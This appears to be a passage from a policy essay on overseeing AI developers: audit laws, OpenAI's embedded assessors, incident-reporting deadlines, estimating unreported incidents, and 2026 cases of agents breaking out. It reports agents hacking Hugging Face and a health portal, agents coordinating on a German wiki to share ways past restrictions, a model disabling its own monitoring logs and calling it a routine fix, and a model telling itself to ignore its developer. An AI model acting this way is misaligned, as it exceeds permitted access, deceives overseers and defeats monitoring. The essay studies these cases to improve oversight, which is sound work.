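California has started by regulating the auditors. Random Lengths News reports that AB 1405 creates a state register for people who audit AI systems and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, signed at about the same time, creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the June version of the bill and explains how the framework would work.

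A state commission would write minimum standards for whether a system complies with California law, and advanced standards for whether it goes substantially further, including whether the developer has followed its own safety procedures. Only auditors with proven expertise could become independent verification organisations, which would assess systems against the advanced standards. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor records. Under the June text, a company would not become liable just for failing to meet one of the commission's standards.

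Neither of these laws seems to require developers to be audited, but the recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November would if the legislature turned them into law. Random Lengths News reports that they call for the state to set baseline standards, and for companies to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the national register of models, was one of the expert advisers.

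### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has let in outside assessors without waiting for such a law. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined third-party assessments as evaluations of models.

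Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. The newsletter thezvi quotes others at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
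| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | OpenAI's models and training runs, through Goodfire's interpretability tools | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

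Much of this is model-level assurance, and Goodfire's work is entirely of that kind. Apollo and METR will both test models and study company records. Transluce is closer to an ordinary auditor because it will examine how OpenAI tests its models, but it can also run its own tests. According to thezvi, none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is probably the first thing a process auditor would look at.

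Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

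Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and may request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go, unredacted, to the Safety and Security Committee. An outside overseer could therefore be left uninformed about internal deployment, where there are no customers to notice a problem.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. According to a report cited in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The newsletter also says that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

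Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that executives ignored a warning, because publishing that finding would not help anyone attack the company.

### Is this what OpenAI promised?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the agreements fall well short of this. She says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee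 who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but Transluce, which has no such dispute with the company, shares the concern about access and says its own is not comparable to an employee's. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

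OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Some restrictions may be justified, because an assessor's laptop could give a thief another way to reach the weights.

The critics are clearly right about the wording of the promise, but for an overseer the most important question is who chooses the evidence. An auditor doesn't need to see all of a company's secrets, and many ordinary employees can't see most of them. But the calculation about copied weights works only if the auditor draws the sample at random. If the company picks the 150 copies, it can pick 150 good ones, and a clean result is then very weak evidence. Approved lists of staff, models and dates create the same difficulty even if OpenAI draws them up in good faith, because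 nobody knows in advance where the problems are.

The agreements partly make up for this by letting the assessors discuss the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An overseer could learn from a refusal, particularly if OpenAI repeatedly turned down one kind of request. Anthropic has proposed a framework for legislation, summarised by the California committee, that would give evaluators more freedom. They would keep confidential details secret but could otherwise publish their concerns, including concerns about how the developer had treated them during the review.

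The limits may already be affecting the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access, and researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

### Good procedure, unsafe model

Even if OpenAI gave an auditor everything, the company could have followed every rule and still released a dangerous model. Its staff might have run the right tests on the right version, recorded every approval and responded to every alarm, while the model recognised the tests and behaved well until they were over. The records would be accurate, and the auditor would give the company a clean report. Gomez and colleagues, who favour broad audits, accept that examining the model gives the strongest direct evidence about dangerous abilities.

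Defenders of process audits can reply that model tests also miss a lot. A model test won't show that a spy could steal the weights, or that managers overruled the safety team. An auditor can also judge how far to trust the company's own tests, for example by checking how long the testers had and whether anyone repeated a test until the model passed. And a careful company should find more of its models' faults than a careless one, even if it doesn't find them all.

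Some invented figures show how strong this reply is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, and that the developer's procedures pass an audit for 90% of the safe models but only 60% of the bad ones. Then 885 models pass, of which 30 are bad, so a pass reduces the chance of a problem from 5% to 3.4%. Of the 115 that fail, 20 are bad, so a failure raises the chance to about 17%. The overseer learns much more from a failure, so it can reasonably delay a release because the company's records are disorganized, even though good records alone wouldn't justify approving a powerful model.

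The figures also depend on careless companies producing more dangerous models. That is likely for dangers that careful staff can find, such as an untested filter. If no one can find a danger, good and bad procedures will miss it equally often, and the audit will provide no evidence about it. The objection therefore seems right for models that can deceive their testers, but much weaker for ordinary negligence.

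An experiment could fairly easily settle the dispute over access. A developer could let a third party falsify or remove a total of 20 approvals in a copy of its records. One team of auditors would work under terms like Apollo's, and another would choose which files to read and whom to interview. If both teams found about the same number of the altered approvals, critics of OpenAI's agreements would have less reason to worry.

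Finding out whether good procedure makes systems safer would take longer. There are too few frontier companies to repeat the Gujarat trial, but a single company may have hundreds of teams using its agents. Auditors could grade each team's procedures, and the company could count how often that team's agents exceeded their permissions over the next six months. It would need to compare teams that used the same model for similar work, using logs that the teams could not edit. If the agents of well-graded teams exceeded their permissions just as often as the rest, an overseer should stop treating a clean process audit as evidence about what agents will do. If they did so much less often, the overseer should give procedure some weight, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour that the logs can record.

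## Do incident reports reach overseers, and what can be inferred from them?

An agent that exceeds its permissions usually leaves a trace in a log. A regulator learns of the incident only if someone notices the trace, decides that it matters and sends a report, and many incidents go unreported. The conclusions an overseer can draw from a report, or from the lack of one, depend largely on the share of incidents that are reported.

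### From the log to the regulator

Suppose a Californian developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software. On 1 March 2027, the model changes a setting so that the monitoring program stops recording some of the model's actions. In its summary, the model describes the change as a routine fix. Nobody notices until 20 March, when an engineer wonders why the log is so short.

The developer's safety team then has to classify the event. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a "critical safety incident" can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Team members might disagree about whether the risk has increased, and the company itself decides. One might think that any model willing to disable its monitor is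 plainly more dangerous, while another might say that it hid a few lines of a log.

If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is then 4 April, so the report can legally arrive 34 days after the event. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

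The Office must review the report, and the Office or the attorney general may share it with other parts of government. Members of the public can't obtain it under the state's public records law. They can submit their own reports, but the Office doesn't have to review those. From January 2027, the Office must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and governor. The incident in this example might not appear in a summary until January 2028, and by then the developer may have replaced the model twice.

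Evidence can disappear before anyone investigates an incident. If a model changes a setting, an engineer who quickly restores it and clears the model's working files may erase the explanation of why the model changed it. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that companies may have lost or overwritten relevant information by the time they learn of an incident. It therefore says they should keep records beforehand.

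### Four sets of deadlines

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains New York's reporting rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, *Article 73* of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which they can meet by following the voluntary Code of Practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describe the Code's deadlines.

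| Rule | What companies report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, with yearly summaries from 2027; urgent cases go to any appropriate authority |
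| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | 24 hours, as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with yearly summaries from 2028; urgent cases as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days from becoming aware | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | National market regulators |
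| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |

New York's deadline is shorter than California's and also harder to delay. In California, a company might argue that it "discovered" an incident only when its investigation ended. New York's 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

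The EU has the strongest requirements for acting on an incident report. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The company must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are less clear. Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 did not cover general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages did not clearly count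 as either a security breach or serious harm.

California and New York can both fine a large developer for failing to report. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

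A state also has to find out about an incident before it can punish anyone for hiding it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Why most near misses don't count

Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of its model's weights, or a loss of control of the model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. Stolen weights may not lead to harm until months later, when it is too late to get them back. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

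Only the clause on deception can cover an event that hurt nobody, and it does not cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's network without hiding anything from its developer. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that campaigners want a lower threshold so that the law covers more incidents like the hackings of 2026, and that the governor has asked for proposals.

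Both states had considered broader definitions. Late amendments to SB 53 added the condition about death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's original act covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. One of the act's examples, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The amended act replaced this with California's definition.

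Some limit on reporting may be justified, since a company running millions of agents could overwhelm a small office with reports of minor events, such as an agent renaming a file it wasn't asked to touch. To avoid this, the state could ask for a simple monthly list of near misses and full reports only on the serious ones. Large developers already have to send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A list of near misses could go with it.

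### What OpenAI chose to publish

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for publishing cases of misalignment, including ones that did no harm. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI says it will publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled.

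Larger investigations take longer, usually because the case is complex and involves another organisation. In these cases, OpenAI may publish an early notice but has set no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework, on behaviour such as hiding mistakes and uploading files to public websites. SB 53 probably required few of these reports, if any. In the one closest to the law's clause on deception, an unreleased model added instructions to its own summaries to ignore its developer's messages. The framework therefore gives outsiders information that the law doesn't, but OpenAI still decides what to publish and has no deadline in the cases that other people most need to know about.

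A reporting deadline can't shorten the time it takes to notice an incident. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, 11 months before OpenAI published it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* describes another case, in which an agent got into an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data, and told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay by only a few weeks.

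OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, admitted that the company should have been much faster. He added that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear from a company, while others want to know immediately. Article 73 offers a sensible compromise by letting a company send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

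The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA's staff remove names before sharing anything. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving crimes or accidents, and a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days. NASA sends warnings about urgent hazards and publishes a monthly newsletter based on the reports, so people can see that its staff read them.

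AI reporting has only parts of this system. The EU's Code says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records but does not promise companies leniency. Companies have probably also noticed that California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the company's own count of agents it lost control of.

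Extending aviation's protection to AI companies would be a mistake if it excused them for harm. The FAA's protection mostly helps individuals whose honest errors caused no accident. An equivalent for AI could protect an engineer who reports a near miss, and spare a company a fine if it reports one promptly, while still letting people sue when the company's system hurts them.

An independent recipient would be easier to arrange. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't bring lawsuits, but the attorney general, who does, may see the reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest sending different reports to different agencies, such as reports of cyber incidents to a cybersecurity agency. They want any government recipient to be independent, technically competent and able to keep secrets.

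They also propose that developers who contribute safety information should receive it from the others. Companies would then have a selfish reason to report, because other developers' warnings could be useful to them, as United's would have been to TWA. A yearly anonymised summary is a poor substitute, since another developer may not learn from it which safeguard to check.

Even with all this, AI companies may report less than pilots do. Pilots are personally at risk from the hazards they report, whereas an engineer who keeps quiet about a model's near miss may face only minor consequences.

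### How much goes missing

Reporting systems that rely on staff can miss most incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' medical records with hospitals' incident systems and found that staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients, partly because they misunderstood which events counted as harm. Staff at AI developers have to interpret terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is harder than deciding whether a patient was harmed.

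There is no comparable percentage for AI, but there are signs that people miss a good deal. OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the model found every incident that employees had reported, along with others that would have gone undetected. OpenAI researchers have also shown that models can spot misaligned behaviour in conversations where the user hadn't noticed anything wrong and so could hardly have reported it.

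Incident lists compiled by outsiders have different gaps. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, tracks AI incidents reported in the news. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is a typical entry, about visible damage to customers. Kolt and colleagues found in 2024 that the AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports, and similar projects recorded only tangible harms from deployed systems, not near misses. An incident inside a developer would not reach these databases unless someone disclosed it.

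### When no news is good news

An overseer can learn something from an absence of incidents if it knows how many times the system ran. Suppose that every run has the same chance p of an incident and that the runs are independent. The chance of getting through n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the true incident rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no incidents in n runs would be less than 5%. After 3,000 runs without an incident, the overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At a company whose agents do a million tasks a day, up to about 1,000 of those tasks could still go wrong.

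The bound holds only if the overseer would have heard about any incident. If reports of a quarter of incidents reach the overseer, 3,000 runs with no reported incidents show only that the incident rate is below about four in 1,000, and if reports never reach the overseer, those runs provide no evidence about the rate.

A regulator could measure that fraction by having a trusted engineer stage 40 harmless violations among a company's ordinary work, without telling the people responsible for reporting. If ten reports arrived, the regulator could estimate that roughly a quarter of such incidents reach it. The figure would apply only to incidents like the staged ones, and a model that concealed its violations would probably be harder to catch.

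The runs also have to be independent. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks, each repeated 100 times, and an agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the overseer has only about 30 observations, and the bound is roughly 10%. A new version of the model makes the old count less useful because it may behave differently.

A company that reports more incidents isn't necessarily more dangerous. One developer might report 40 incidents in ten million runs, and another four in 100,000. The second reports a tenth as many incidents but at ten times the rate, and if the first has better monitoring, the real difference in rates is larger still. OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Outsiders could not work out the rate without the number of runs and some idea of how hard the company looked.

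### Estimating what nobody reported

Two incomplete lists of incidents can help an overseer estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose a developer has found 50 incidents and outsiders have found 20, with 10 on both lists. The developer found 10 of the outsiders' 20, or half. If it also found half of all the incidents, its 50 imply a total of 100. In general,

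total ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ number on both = (50 × 20) ÷ 10 = 100.

The two lists contain 60 different incidents between them, since 50 + 20 counts the shared 10 twice. About 40 have therefore escaped everyone.

This assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, the developer and the press are both likely to notice a deleted database, and both may miss a subtly falsified record. The resulting overlap makes the developer's search look more thorough than it was, so the estimate is too low.

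The error can be large. Suppose there were really 340 incidents, 40 conspicuous and 300 quiet. The developer found half of the conspicuous ones and a tenth of the quiet ones, which is 20 + 30 = 50. Outsiders found half of the conspicuous ones and none of the quiet ones, which is 20. If they searched independently, about 10 of the conspicuous incidents would be on both lists. The overseer would see the same figures as before and estimate 40 hidden incidents, when there were 280.

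OpenAI's monitoring has the same problem in an extreme form. The monitor found everything that employees had reported, so the formula implies that it missed nothing. More likely, employees mostly reported obvious cases, which the monitor could find easily. A better test would compare the monitor's findings with a random sample of records that people had checked by hand.

The estimate can also be too high. A developer may mostly find incidents inside the company while outsiders find those affecting customers, so few appear on both lists even if few are hidden. Failing to recognise the same incident on both lists also inflates the estimate. Outside researchers won't be able to make this estimate from California's anonymised summaries because they can't reliably match incidents. The Office of Emergency Services could, because it receives reports from both developers and the public, but it would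 have to read the public's reports.

### Reports about yesterday's models

Incident reports only describe failures that have already happened. People who want models tested before release object that this is too late when the harm is irreversible. This is a serious problem, because a new model may fail in a way that no earlier one did.

People usually reply that near misses come before disasters, as one did at the mountain near Washington. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need reports so they can step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe. This is a good reason to collect reports of near misses, but SB 53 in most cases requires a report only after someone is hurt.

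The reply is most convincing when the same weakness keeps producing small failures. If an agent uses other people's passwords to finish a harmless task, its developer can see how it might get into a power station's network. The developer can then fix the access controls without knowing exactly what a later model will do. The reply doesn't help much with a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do something drastic, or with a person who asks a model for help with a weapon just once.

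Researchers could find out how often warnings precede serious incidents by searching the developer's older logs for smaller versions of each incident. They would also have to count similar near misses that no serious incident followed. Otherwise almost any odd event would look like a warning in hindsight, and a regulator that treated every odd event as a warning would soon have more than it could investigate.

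## Which signals found the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into other people's computer systems, or posted messages on websites where their developers hadn't meant them to post. In most cases the agents had more internet access than the developer intended, either because they had found a way to get it or because someone had given it to them by mistake. The incidents were noticed by different people in different ways, so they are a rough test of what an overseer can learn without testing a model or reading its internals.

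The lag in this table is the time from the start of an incident until the public learned of it or, in the Australian case, until the government did.

| Incident | Dates | Who noticed first | Signal | Lag | What model tests had shown beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July; disclosed 16 July; traced to OpenAI 20 July | Hugging Face | Its own security monitoring | 5 days | How well the models could hack, but not whether they would attack systems outside the task |
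| Posts on a German wiki | From 24 May; reported 4 September | A moderator, who removed them as spam; later, four outside researchers | Public posts, about 18,000 in all | 103 days | Unclear |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June; OpenAI told the government on 10 September | OpenAI | A search of its stored data in August | 84 days | Unclear |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April; disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | A review of its past tests | Three to four months for the earliest | Unclear; the models were undergoing cybersecurity tests |
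| Anthropic's fourth incident | Disclosed in September | Anthropic | A later search, after the first review missed it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta's incidents, and any at Google | Meta's reported by September | Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's first three cases involved three versions of its Claude model. The models got into the working systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access during a test, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026). Anthropic's first review found at most three of the four incidents now known, even though the company was searching its own records and knew what sort of thing to look for.

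Much less is public about the other companies. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has said its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Google may have had incidents too, if OpenAI's spokesperson is right that every major lab has identified the problem.

The last column is the weakest part of the table. To compare outside signals fairly with model tests, we would need the developers' predictions for these models, dated before the incidents. Several of the models were unreleased, so there may have been no public safety report containing such predictions.

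### How Hugging Face found the intruder

Hugging Face runs a platform where programmers share AI models and datasets. Its security software records what happens on its machines, and a language model separates real warnings from everyday noise in those records. In July, a combination of several related warnings raised the alarm, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face published its account on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The break-in began on Saturday 11 July, so the alarm probably came two to five days later. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

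Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It had AI agents build a timeline, list the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which was possible because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. A victim without a suitable model ready might have taken much longer to understand the log.

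Hugging Face could tell from the log that the intruder was a system of autonomous agents, but not which model powered them. The main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for a test. Hugging Face had wrongly suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

OpenAI didn't know this either. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

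On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm about agents attacking the company's internal systems. This activity hadn't contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it led investigators to an outside account where agents had been storing files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

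This match is about as strong as an outside signal gets. Two unconnected intruders would hardly ever hold the same stolen credentials and use the same storage account, so the likelihood ratio is very large. But the match required both companies' records. An overseer could make such matches faster by sending a victim's evidence to every large developer at once and requiring each to search its logs. Doing so on 16 July might have saved up to four days, and OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on the last of those days.

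### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alarm came on 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal service. Responders found that someone had taken over the service with administrator privileges. OpenAI shut down the affected copy and closed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

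OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. An auditor reading the June records might well have asked why the test was still running, even without understanding the models. But OpenAI picked out these warnings in hindsight. Its staff presumably deal with many false alarms, and without knowing how many, nobody can judge how strong each of these warnings was.

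Model tests hadn't given a better warning. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and use flaws in software, and OpenAI didn't write a test of whether a model would attack systems outside its task until after the incident. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to do so fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. If OpenAI had run this test in June under those conditions, the result would probably have been reassuring. It might have been right about customers' use of the model but badly wrong about what the model would do in OpenAI's research environment.

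The training records contained a clearer sign. OpenAI searched the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs only after the break-in. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that training had in some cases rewarded them for it.

### Four researchers and a German wiki

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the open web for other AI agents. They had no access to OpenAI's models or records. Willison (2026) describes their search in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

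They asked Kimi K3, a language model, to list kinds of software that an agent with limited web access might still be able to write to. Its answer included early wikis, websites that any visitor can edit. They used a script to look into each category and asked Kimi for examples. Its second example of wiki software was UseModWiki, which appears to run DSEWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers.

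Agents had posted about 18,000 messages to each other under more than 3,700 names on a handful of wikis, mostly DSEWiki, according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*. They swapped answers to test questions and shared tips for avoiding OpenAI's restrictions.

The site's moderator had noticed some of this long before. The agents started posting on DSEWiki on 24 May, and by 2 June the moderator had begun removing their posts as spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. Some agents noticed that pages were disappearing and made backup copies. The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

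The moderator of the German wiki saw the OpenAI agents' posts after nine days, two weeks before the worst of the activity and more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August, which is true only in the sense that nobody outside OpenAI seems to have recognised what the posts were. The owner of a small website has little reason to think that a flood of odd edits matters to anyone else. An overseer that collected and compared complaints about such edits might have found the wiki in June.

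### Working out whose agents they were

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes the researchers' clues that the agents came from OpenAI. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The agents worked at superhuman speed on the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests. OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly.

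None of these clues proves much alone. Anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and Microsoft has many customers. Together the clues are more persuasive. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the researchers began with a 20% chance that the agents were OpenAI's, or odds of 1 to 4. If the names were five times as likely with OpenAI's agents as with anyone else's, and the use of Microsoft's servers three times as likely, the odds become 15 to 4, or about 79%. If the staff visits were also ten times as likely with OpenAI's agents, the odds become 150 to 4, or about 97%.

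The visits may not be strong evidence, though. OpenAI's employees might have gone to look because somebody told them about the names, even if a prankster had chosen them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. This timing makes a prank slightly less likely, because a prankster's agents would have had less reason to stop then.

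OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Four people had correctly attributed the agents to OpenAI using a language model, a script and public pages.

The posts don't make clear what the agents were being tested on or how so many of them found the same obscure wiki. Ars Technica reports that they were probably in a test of their hacking abilities, while Willison describes a web research test. Willison suggests that training may have taught the agents where to look, but only OpenAI has the records that would show whether he is right.

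Attribution also gets much harder when agents don't identify who runs them. After the report came out, volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and many weren't independently confirmed. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) explains that the volunteers could read the posts but mostly couldn't tell which company was running the agents. If an overseer knows only that some company has lost track of its agents, it can do little except perhaps ask every company about them.

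The original four also kept looking, and Byrd told Fortune (2026) that their later findings pointed to agent activity before and after the period in their first report. The table may therefore understate how long the activity lasted and how many posts there were.

It isn't clear how much of this OpenAI already knew. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks before the report. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so it may have known before the public did. If so, OpenAI had already detected the incident when the researchers revealed it, but had not made it public.

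### What only the transcripts could show

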